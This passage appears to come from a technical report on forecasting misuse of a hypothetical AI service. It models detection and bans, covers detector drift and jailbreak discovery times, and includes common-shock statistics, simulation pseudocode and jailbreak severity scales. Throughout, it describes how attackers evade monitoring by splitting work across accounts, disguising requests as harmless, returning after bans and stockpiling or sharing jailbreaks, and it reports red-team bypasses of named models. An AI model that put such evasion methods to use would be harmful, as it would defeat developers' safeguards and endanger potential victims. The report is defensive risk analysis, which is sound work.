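At 100 requests, the share of attackers who finish rises from 0.6% to about 5%, even though average detection per request falls only from 5% to 4.8%. If every attacker faced that average, only 0.8% would finish. Nearly all the escapes come from the small group with the better method, for whom each extra request adds little risk. A red team that reports only an average detection rate would miss this increase.

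Bans give little protection against harms that require only a few answers (the top rows), so the developer has to block the answers themselves. For the middle rows, the estimate of k matters a great deal, and k may fall as models improve. If a better model can give in 30 answers what used to take 100, the share of adversaries who finish rises from 0.6% to 21% with no change in monitoring.

Detection also takes reviewers' time. Checking the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests on the hypothetical service would mean reading 10 million a month. Human review is more practical if the developer confines sensitive subjects to a separate channel with identity checks. If that channel received 10 million requests a month, reviewers would have 10,000 to read. They also have to act quickly, since a ban comes too late if confirming a case takes a week and the attacker can send 100 requests in a day.

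Then there is the question of whether a ban lasts. Let r be the chance that a banned attacker opens a new account and continues from the same point. The chance of eventually finishing becomes

[(1 − d)/(1 − dr)]^k.

With a 5% chance of detection per request, an attacker's chance of completing 100 requests is 0.6% if nobody returns after a ban, 7.4% if half return after each ban, and 59% if 90% do. If everyone always returns, everyone finishes, after about five bans on average, so bans only delay attackers, as in the uplift model. The length of the delay depends on the identity checks. In the earlier example, getting round a ban took five days, so ten requests took a week in all. If attackers could buy verified accounts and return within a day, those requests would take three days.

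Attackers can also split a project across several accounts, so that banning one does not end it and no single account reveals its purpose. Or they can divide it into requests that each look harmless. Both methods weaken monitoring that judges each request or account separately, and the second may leave nothing for a reviewer to notice. A developer can respond by linking accounts and judging their activity together, but it should not count on the 99.4% figure for organised groups.

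A developer sees only the attackers it catches. With uniform 5% detection, it would catch about 170 attackers for each one who escaped. If one in 20 attackers has the better method, it would catch only about 19 for each one who escaped. The same number of bans can therefore occur with very different numbers of successful attackers, and only tests with unfamiliar methods can help the developer tell the two cases apart.

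### How quickly detectors age

A detection rate measured at release will fall over time. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured the decline using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

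If all 500,000 monthly attempts on the invented service were jailbreaks of this kind, the detector would miss 27,500 instead of 1,000. The number it caught would fall by only about 5%, so a developer watching the number of flags would hardly notice the change.

Weekly retraining prevented most of the decline, even without new human labels. Each week, the detector labelled the latest requests itself, and Piet and colleagues retrained it on those labels. Averaged over the test period, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on correct labels did no better. The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could still recognise most of them each week. It also needed enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the retrained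 detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than a detector they never retrained.

Sudden changes in jailbreaks were much harder for the retrained detector to catch. The researchers tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the training data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Another system, which tests whether a suspected jailbreak also works with other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79% respectively. This second system was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it alongside the detector to find new jailbreak methods.

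These figures probably understate how fast a detector becomes outdated against determined attackers. About three-quarters of the jailbreaks come from a simulation that used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which ones people would have used. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it, so their data show ordinary drift but not the direct response to a classifier that Dalvi and colleagues warned about. An attacker watching for refusals could abandon a method as soon as the detector learned to catch it.

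### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Official tests give some idea of how hard the best safeguards now are to break. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the time this took had risen sharply for some of them. Its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The same task took more than seven hours and required a new method on another leading model released six months later.

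Results from 2026 do not clearly continue that trend. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, collects several of them. In January, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of its new classifiers. In April, AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Claude Fable 5, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. CNAS attributes much of the reversal to an automated attack method that AISI developed in February.

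Within days of Fable 5's release in June, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly bypassed its safeguards, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass potentially narrow and non-universal, while officials stressed the credibility of the partner that had reported it. A forecaster who counted it as equivalent to AISI's jailbreaks would be treating different types of jailbreak as the same, which is why CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks by severity.

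Jailbreaking times also vary between companies and subjects. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about such tests, said it took around 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. AISI found that requests outside biology were often much easier to jailbreak, even on the same model, so a developer should not assume that the seven hours for biological misuse also applies to fraud or hacking.

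Attackers can together do far more than seven expert hours of work. If each of the invented service's 500,000 monthly attempts took five minutes, its attackers would spend about 42,000 hours a month. Even if only 1% of that time were as productive as an expert's, it would equal about 420 expert hours, or 60 times the seven hours. They would not necessarily find 60 universal jailbreaks, because many would repeat the same failed ideas and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than an expert. But if even one attacker found a jailbreak and shared it, thousands of others could use it.

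### Jailbreaks kept for later

The attacks a developer sees today may not be the best that attackers have. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models someone who has found a strong jailbreak and must decide when to use it. Using it makes discovery and repair more likely, while a later model could do more valuable work. The essay assumes that a saved jailbreak's chance of still working halves every h months, and that its value if it works grows by one unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

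U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative.

The essay sets τ at about 4.3 months, based on estimates by the research organisation METR of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months before using it. By then it has a 47% chance of still working and, if it does, is worth about four times as much, so its expected value is 1.9 times today's. If the half-life is less than about three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

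A developer that repairs weaknesses quickly gives attackers less reason to save jailbreaks for later. It might see more attacks in the short term even as its long-term risk falls. A developer that sees few strong attacks cannot tell from this alone whether attackers lack good methods or are saving the ones they have. The risk is greatest just after the release of a much more capable model, when a forecast based on attacks on the previous model would be too low.

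The model leaves out some reasons for attackers to act now. A criminal who needs money this month may not wait a year to earn more, and a group that fears arrest may not expect to be active by then. An attacker can also use a jailbreak sparingly in the meantime. The assumption about value could be wrong in either direction, since a stronger model may be no more useful for a simple scam but far more useful for a complex attack. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others do with undisclosed software flaws, but the essay gives no direct evidence.

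### Moving to another model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whose requests one model refuses will probably try several more. That could work, because its tests found some models much cheaper to jailbreak than others. Using the same tools against four leading models, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000.

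In the terms of Dalvi and colleagues, switching to a different model may be an attacker's cheapest disguise. An attacker who would gain $1,000 has no reason to spend $14,000 jailbreaking Fable 5 when a $58 jailbreak of Grok would do. A $14,000 cost would not necessarily stop everyone, since the novices in the uplift model may have up to $30,000. FAR.AI's figures are the cost of finding a jailbreak with its own tools, so an attacker who copies one from a forum could pay nothing.

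Displacement reduces a safeguard's benefit without changing the developer's own figures. If a new classifier prevents 500 successes a month on the invented service, the developer records 500 fewer successes. But if 60% of them happen on other models instead, the world has only 200 fewer. The 60% is invented, and neither the leaderboard nor AISI's tests measure how many refused attackers switch. A developer cannot see where its former users go, but it can account for displacement in the uplift model by letting p_none describe a world without its model but with all the others. The uplift then falls if a rival's weakly protected model is equally capable.

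If a developer's model is well ahead of the alternatives, attackers who switch to another get less useful help. That lead may not last long. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot ban users or fix jailbreaks in copies they already have. Strong safeguards on the leading models still delay wide access to new capabilities, and AISI describes this delay as a buffer in which others can prepare defences.

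A service can gain attackers even if its developer changes nothing, because some may move there when another company tightens its safeguards or bans a large group. If 5,000 attackers moved to the hypothetical service and behaved like those already there, the adversarial share of users would rise from 0.01% to 0.015%, and successful attacks would rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a month.

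## Forecasting the number of incidents

A developer can multiply the best guesses for each factor, which gives 1,000 successful attacks a month for the invented service. That figure doesn't show how high the number could go in a bad month, which depends mostly on events that help many attackers at once. For example, one published jailbreak could produce as many successful attacks in a month as ordinary attempts produce in 20 years.

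### The chance of at least one success

Feng and colleagues extend SABER, their method for predicting the success of repeated attacks, to a service's mixed traffic. Each request is harmful with probability p_h and benign otherwise, and benign requests never count as successes. If harmful requests succeed with average probability θ and all N requests are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p_hθ)^N.

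(The formula printed in their appendix omits p_h, so it holds only if every request is harmful.)

On the invented service, p_h is 0.005% and θ is 0.2%, so the chance of at least one success passes 50% after about 7 million requests, which the service receives in half an hour. Like the aggregate risk described earlier, the chance over a month is too close to 100% to be useful. It would still be 99.995% if better safeguards cut expected successes from 1,000 to 10, so the developer has to forecast the number of successes instead.

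The probability of at least one incident is more informative for a single narrow goal. If all the harmful requests pursue the same randomly chosen goal, this probability is about 1 − c(Np_h)^(−α) under the Beta model, with c and α as before. Even with all 500,000 attempts aimed at that goal, it would be only about 60%, because many goals are almost impossible to achieve.

### Why a Poisson forecast is too narrow

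If successes occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k successes) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!,

where λ is the expected number. *A comparative analysis*, a review of models for insurance claims, lists the property that matters most here, which is that the variance equals the mean. (*A comparative analysis of several multivariate zero-inflated and zero-modified models* (2022) is its full title.) With λ at 1,000, the standard deviation is √1,000, or about 32, which gives the earlier range of 940 to 1,060.

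No developer knows λ that precisely. In the earlier example, the estimate from a detector tested on a million known benign accounts ranged from 3,400 to 16,600 adversarial accounts. At 0.1 successes per account, that gives 340 to 1,660 successes, a range eleven times as wide as the Poisson range.

Banks have a similar problem with operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures. They usually model the yearly number with either a Poisson or a negative binomial distribution, according to *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010). The negative binomial starts from a Poisson count but lets the rate vary according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers. Its variance is

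μ + μ²/φ,

where μ is the mean and a smaller φ means more variation in the rate. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026) derives the distribution this way for insurance claims, and interprets the extra variance as shocks to the conditions in a particular period.

When φ is 9, the rate has a standard deviation of a third of its mean, which roughly matches the uncertainty in the detector example. The standard deviation of the count is then 335 instead of 32, and 95% of months have between roughly 450 and 1,750 incidents.

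Variation between accounts has a much smaller effect than variation that all accounts share. Suppose each account has its own success rate, because some goals are easier than others. With φ at 0.1 for each account, the variance of each account's count doubles, but the standard deviation of the total rises only from 32 to 45, because easy and hard goals largely cancel out across 10,000 accounts. They cancel less if a few accounts make most of the attempts. If the 100 capable accounts from the earlier example each spent all 2,500 attempts on one goal, the standard deviation would be about 280 under the Beta model.

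A developer can check whether its past monthly incident counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. If the counts were Poisson with a constant mean of 1,000, the standard deviation of twelve monthly counts would exceed 45 in only about one year in 40. *Pricing cyber insurance for a large-scale network* (2020) used a formal test for this on simulated infections in a computer network, and chose the negative binomial over the Poisson as a result.

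### Common shocks

A negative binomial with φ = 9 allows for a month with twice the usual number of successes, but not one with 250 times as many. To allow for such a month, the model has to include a common shock, which is a single event that raises many attackers' success rates at once.

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) divides cyber risks into three types: idiosyncratic risks, which affect firms separately; systematic risks, which affect many firms together; and systemic risks, which spread from firm to firm. Misuse risks can be divided the same way. An attacker's own luck is idiosyncratic, a universal jailbreak that works for everyone is systematic, and attackers recruiting or teaching one another is systemic.

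*Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) gives a simple model of a common shock. Each risk has its own events, and a separate Poisson process with rate λ_C produces events that strike every risk at once. Each risk's count is still Poisson, but any two counts now have a covariance of λ_C. For n accounts with an average of λ successes each, the variance of the total is

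nλ + n(n − 1)λ_C.

On the invented service, n is 10,000 and λ is 0.1. Suppose a shared event gives every adversarial account one success once in 1,000 months, on average. This event accounts for only 1% of expected successes but raises the standard deviation of the total from 32 to 318. A developer that studied accounts one at a time would see nothing unusual, because each account's count would still look Poisson.

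Insurers can make the same mistake, as Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, show with an invented portfolio of ten companies. In an average year, one event hits a single company, one hits two companies, and so on up to one that hits all ten, for 55 incidents in total. They calculate the number of incidents that the insurer will stay within in 99.5% of years:

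| How often the insurer recognises that an incident belongs to a shared event | Expected incidents | 99.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 55 | 113 |
| Half the time | 55 | 90 |
| Never | 55 | 76 |

In all three rows, the insurer counts every incident, so it estimates each company's average risk correctly. It learns that its limit was too low only when an extreme year arrives. If it recognises shared causes half the time, its estimate of how often any two companies both have incidents from a shared cause is a quarter of the true rate, because it has to recognise the cause at both.

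An AI developer that only counts successes is in the bottom row. To do better, its investigators need to record which method each attacker used. Zeller and Scherer point out that some shared causes are easy to recognise, such as the flaws in Microsoft Exchange that attackers used against an estimated 60,000 organisations in 2021. Others are hard to trace because the damage appears later or in a different system. A jailbreak that each attacker rewords slightly may be equally hard to trace.

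Real data offer some support for common shocks. *Modeling discrete common-shock risks through matrix distributions* (2025) fits a model to 708 claims from two related types of insurance and finds a sizeable common component in all three versions of the model. But the paper cautions that the model may be flexible enough to fit the data even if there was no real shock. Insurance research gives a developer a good method for modelling shocks but no figures for how often jailbreaks cause them.

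### One universal jailbreak

Suppose each month on the invented service has a 5% chance of a universal jailbreak that every adversarial account adopts, raising the success rate to 50% for the whole month. In the other 95% of months the rate is 0.2%. The 500,000 attempts then produce 1,000 successes in an ordinary month and 250,000 in a shock month, and the mean is

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 250,000 = 13,450.

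Hardly any month would come near 13,450. The median is about 1,000, and shock months supply 93% of expected successes.

The effect of the shock depends on what the developer counts as an incident. If each account makes 50 attempts, the Beta model from earlier gives these figures:

| What counts as one incident | Ordinary month | Shock month | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful attempt | 1,000 | 250,000 | 13,450 |
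| An account with at least one success | 675 | Nearly 10,000 | 1,140 |
| An account with at least 20 successes | Almost none | 9,400 | 470 |

The shock multiplies successful attempts by 250 but successful accounts by only about 15, because only 10,000 accounts can succeed. The top row suits harms such as phishing, where each answer can be used on a new victim. The middle row suits harms where one answer is enough and further answers add little. The bottom row suits harms that take many answers. Almost all the risk of these harms comes from shock months, so a forecast based on ordinary months would put it near zero.

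Over a year, the chance of at least one shock is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A year without a shock has about 12,000 successes, and a year with exactly one has about 261,000. The mean is 161,400, so a correct forecast of the mean would look far too high in more than half of all years.

### How likely is a shock?

The mean is almost proportional to the probability of a shock. At 1% a month the mean is 3,490, and at 10% it is 25,900. A developer can learn very little about this probability from its own history. Twelve months without a shock are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a probability of up to 22% a month. Five years without one would lower that bound to about 5%, but by then the developer would have replaced its models and safeguards several times.

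Red-teaming provides more evidence, but still not enough. Anthropic's new classifiers withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, equally skilled attackers could still find one as often as about every 570 hours. Under the earlier assumptions, the invented service's attackers put in the equivalent of about 420 expert hours a month, so they could have up to a 52% chance of finding one each month. Lowering that bound to 5% would take about 25,000 hours of red-teaming without a success. The chance of a shock is lower than the chance of a discovery, since whoever finds a jailbreak may keep it private.

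The probability of a high success rate also differs greatly between models. If a model is as cheap to jailbreak as the weakest two in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its developer should treat a high success rate as normal rather than as a 5% risk.

Insurers who lack data on rare events ask experts. CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* reports a survey of 93 cybersecurity specialists about widespread malware and cloud outages, conducted partly to test the assumptions in catastrophe models. An AI developer could survey jailbreak specialists in the same way, then publish its incident forecast at several shock probabilities so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the experts' judgement.

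Insurers of AI systems are also relying on judgement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk of one cause producing losses for many policyholders as currently low or manageable. It predicts that this will change quickly as businesses come to depend on a small number of model providers.

### Patches and new attackers

The figure of 250,000 assumes the jailbreak works for a whole month, but a developer that notices it will try to block it. *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) gives a similar reason why Poisson models fail for banks. Once a bank fixes a recurring computer fault, similar failures become less likely, but a Poisson process assumes that past failures don't affect the chance of future ones.

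If attackers make their attempts at random times through a 30-day month, the time to a patch has these effects:

| Days the jailbreak works | Successes in the shock month | Accounts with at least one success | Mean successes over all months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,300 | 6,000 | 1,420 |
| 3 | 25,900 | 9,300 | 2,250 |
| 7 | 59,100 | Nearly 10,000 | 3,900 |
| 30 | 250,000 | Nearly 10,000 | 13,450 |

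Patching the jailbreak after three days prevents about 90% of the successes but reduces the number of accounts that succeed by only about 7%, since most attackers need just a few tries while the jailbreak works. If one answer is enough to cause harm, even a fast patch comes too late. Keeping the jailbreak from spreading helps more. If only a tenth of the accounts learned of it and it worked all month, there would be 25,900 successes, as with the three-day patch, but only about 1,600 accounts would succeed.

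The days in the table run from the attackers' first use of the jailbreak, so they include the time the developer takes to notice it. There is little public evidence on this delay. Following the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, access returned after 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). But the return also depended on the US government, and nobody could use the bypass while the model was offline. Anthropic maintains that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive security work, so the case is a poor guide to how long a universal jailbreak would last.

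Patches can also be incomplete. If a patch blocked 99% of the successes from a universal jailbreak and attackers kept using the jailbreak, their success rate would fall from 50% to 0.5%, still two and a half times the ordinary rate. Patching also inconveniences other users. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding.

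News of a jailbreak may also attract people who had never tried to misuse the model. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) represents this kind of contagion with a Hawkes process, in which each attack raises the rate of further attacks for a while. If each attacker draws in m others on average, and each of those draws in m more, the original number grows by a factor of

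1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m), for m below 1.

With m at 0.5, the number of adversarial accounts would double. If the newcomers were as active as the other adversarial accounts and the developer didn't patch the jailbreak, a shock month would have 500,000 successes from 20,000 accounts. If m were 1 or more, the number of accounts would keep growing until the developer fixed the jailbreak or the supply of potential attackers ran out. Newcomers arrive gradually, so a fast patch would also keep many of them from arriving.

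### Simulating a month

With so many parts, simulation is easier than a formula. The developer invents a month by drawing each unknown at random from its plausible range, counts the incidents, and repeats this many times:

```
repeat 100,000 times:
    share = draw a plausible adversarial share
    n = number of accounts × share
    shock = yes with probability 5%
    if shock:
        draw the days on which the jailbreak works
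        add newly attracted attackers to n
    for each of the n adversarial accounts:
        attempts = draw a number of attempts
        p = draw the success rate for the account's goal
        for each attempt, in order of time:
            rate = 50% if the jailbreak works that day, otherwise p
            record a success with probability rate
            if the developer bans the account, go to the next account
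    save total successes and the number of accounts that succeeded
report the mean, the median and the chance of exceeding each limit
```

Anything that affects all attackers together needs a single draw per month, so the shock line belongs outside the loop over accounts. If it were inside the loop, each account would get its own 5% chance of a jailbreak. The mean in the worked example would still be 13,450 successes, but nearly all simulated months would fall between 12,400 and 14,500, and none would have 250,000.

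If the developer doesn't know whether the service has 5,000 adversarial accounts or 15,000, that uncertainty lasts all year, so a simulation of the year should draw the adversarial share once and use it for all twelve months. With φ at 9 and no shocks, the yearly total then has a mean of 12,000 and a standard deviation of about 4,000. Drawing a new share every month would let high and low draws cancel, which would cut the standard deviation to about 1,160 and make the developer far too confident.

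Capable attackers make more attempts and succeed more often, so the program should draw the number of attempts and the success rate from the same type of attacker. *Dynamic operational risk* (2009) models a similar dependence in banking by making the rates of different losses random and linking them. It also combines a bank's own records with outside data and expert opinion, as a misuse forecast must.

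A forecast can easily count the effect of bans twice. If the developer takes the distribution of attempts from its logs, past bans have already reduced the number of attempts, and the forecast's ban step will reduce it again. The developer should either remove that step or first estimate how many attempts the banned accounts would have made if they had not been banned.

The last line of the program reports the chance of exceeding a limit because percentiles can mislead when a shock is possible. In the worked example, raising the probability of a shock from 4.9% to 5.1% moves the 95th percentile from an ordinary month's figure to about 250,000, while the chance of more than 10,000 successes barely changes. The simulation also needs many runs. The standard error of the mean would be about 1,700 with 1,000 runs and about 170 with 100,000.

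### Common errors

A developer can catch most of the mistakes below by comparing the forecast with its logs, audits and past months.

| Error | Effect on the forecast | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the red team's success rate by all requests | Far too high | More successes than attempts |
| Treating every flagged account as adversarial | Too high | Reviewers find that most flagged accounts are benign |
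| Using the share of goals reached in many tries as the rate per attempt | Too high | The "rate" rises when testers are allowed more tries |
| Averaging the success rate over accounts instead of attempts | Too low if the busiest attackers are the most skilled | The busiest accounts succeed more often than the rest |
| Applying bans to attempt counts that already reflect them | Too low | Simulated accounts make fewer attempts than those in the logs |
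| Using a Poisson distribution when the rate is uncertain or varies | Mean unaffected, range too narrow | Past monthly counts have a variance well above their mean |
| Leaving out common shocks | Mean and worst months too low | Many successful accounts used the same method within a few days |
| Drawing a separate shock for each account | Mean unaffected, worst months too low | No simulated month is far from the average |
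| Keeping the number of attackers fixed during a shock | Too low | New accounts try the published jailbreak in their first requests |
| Mixing successful attempts with successful accounts | Too high or too low | The forecast number of successful accounts exceeds the number of adversarial accounts |

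## From incidents to expected harm

The same number of successful attempts can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose the invented service has 1,000 successes in a month, all of them phishing messages, and each adds $50 to what the scammer would have stolen anyway. The month's harm is $50,000. If one of the 1,000 were instead a working software attack that added $5 million, the harm would be about 100 times as large. To get from incidents to harm, the developer has to estimate how much each success adds, which depends on what the attacker could have done without the model.

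### Harm compared with what?

The forecast should count only uplift, which is the expected harm the model adds to what would have happened without it. Clymer and colleagues derive uplift from the time an attacker needs, but a developer can also calculate it directly in money. Suppose a fraudster without the model would have a 20% chance of taking $10,000, for an expected harm of $2,000. With the model, the chance rises to 30% and the amount to $12,000, so the expected harm is $3,600. The uplift is $1,600, less than half of the expected harm from the fraud committed with the model. If the fraudster would never have tried without the model, the whole $3,600 is uplift.

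The baseline, which is the harm without the model, rises as other tools improve. If a rival's free model let the same fraudster succeed 28% of the time and take $12,000, the uplift would fall to $240, although victims would lose as much as before.

Something similar happened with software exploits in 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong exploit-building abilities, and simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. From then on, a jailbroken Claude model added less to what an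 attacker could do. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains from the comparison, but outsiders can test the claims about GLM-5.3 because its weights are public.

Developers also use the baseline to defend themselves. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the reported jailbreak had shown. If so, the jailbreak provided little uplift, even if it worked reliably.

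The argument that a model adds little harm beyond existing tools has a weakness when several developers use it at once. If two equally capable models give attackers the same help, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, even though withdrawing both would prevent the harm. Steady growth in harm can also go unnoticed if the baseline moves with each release. If each of ten releases raises expected harm by 10% over the best existing tool, each developer reports a small uplift while the total grows 2.6-fold.

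A fixed baseline avoids both problems. OpenAI, for example, has defined one of its thresholds for biological and chemical help relative to the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline attributes to a developer harm that its safeguards cannot prevent, because attackers can now get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the choice of baseline an open question. A developer can report uplift against both baselines, using today's alternatives to judge its own safeguards and a fixed date to track how much AI in general has increased the danger.

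The comparison should also include only tools that attackers can use. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* trained the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. The trained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. That is reassuring about gpt-oss's abilities, but o3 is a fair baseline only for attackers who can get past its safeguards.

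### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that builds the moving baseline into the rating of a jailbreak. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers hacking only and has four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many distinct offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
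- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Assessors may raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

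Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives no capability gain and the jailbreak rates 0. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

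Other scales treat the baseline differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, bases 40% of its score on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, 30% on how many subjects it works on, and 30% on how dangerous the outputs are. Its formula has no term for what attackers could already do, so the Log4Shell jailbreak could score the same in 2021 and today. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system that grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

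A severity level adds information that a success rate doesn't include. Two jailbreaks may each work half the time, but one may produce a textbook explanation and the other an exploit that no public tool could build. The severity axes also affect different parts of the forecast. Capability gain affects the uplift from a success, and breadth affects how many goals the jailbreak can serve. The other two axes affect how many attackers will use it and how soon, and so how large a common shock it could cause.

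The levels still don't measure the amount of harm. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but doesn't specify the multiple. A level 4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a level 1 if each step is a factor of three, and 1,000 times as serious if each step is a factor of ten. Averaging levels is therefore misleading. With steps of ten, a level 1 and a level 3 jailbreak are together about five times as serious as two level 2 jailbreaks, although both pairs have the same average level.

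A level also describes a technique, not what people did with it. A medium jailbreak that 5,000 people use for a month may do far more damage than a critical one that a researcher reports privately and the developer fixes the next day. Software security has long had the same problem. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* identifies the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws, as the model for Anthropic's scale. Many security teams combine those ratings with a separate estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. A forecast of AI misuse needs a similar estimate for each jailbreak, as well as an estimate of the damage an attack would do.

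### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The nonprofit SaferAI tried to estimate damage directly in December 2025. Its paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine types of attack, from amateurs' phishing scams to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates the yearly damage from each type by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, which is much the same chain as in a misuse forecast.

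An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones. Small improvements across the steps compound. If AI raised the chance at each of ten steps from 80% to 85%, the chance of completing all ten would rise from 11% to 20%.

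The team first estimated every factor for a world where attackers get no significant help from AI, using mostly older data. It then linked the factors to two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discussed and revised their answers.

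Nine security specialists did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI estimated that the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The specialists also expected AI to raise total risk by much more than the model did, over ten times as much in some comparisons.

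In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The team attributed each increase to its factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. For example, if the number of attackers doubled and the chance of success tripled, the number of attackers would account for 39% of the increase and the chance of success for 61%. No single factor dominated across the scenarios, and one that contributed a lot in one scenario often contributed little in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

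In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, AI seemed to reduce expected damage. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled hackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which Murray and colleagues think contributed to the lower averages.

The models assume that defences stay fixed and that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. For an AI with safeguards, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the results by the chance that an attacker gets such access, which depends on the success rates and bans discussed earlier. The results are also dated, because the best AI in the study solved only 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, but consider the results useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.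 They published the figures partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Because the uncertain factors are multiplied together, giving them a narrow range can lower the average. Suppose the developer's best guesses for the invented service are 10,000 adversarial accounts, 50 attempts each, a success rate of 0.2% and an uplift of $5,000 per success. Multiplied together, these give $5 million a month. The developer is 90% sure that each guess is within a factor of ten of the truth. Assume that the four errors are independent and that each factor is log-normal, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed.

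On a normal curve, the middle 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. The natural logarithm of each factor therefore has a standard deviation of

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40.

Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. For the product,

σ = √(4 × 1.40²) = 2.80.

The 90% interval then extends by a factor of

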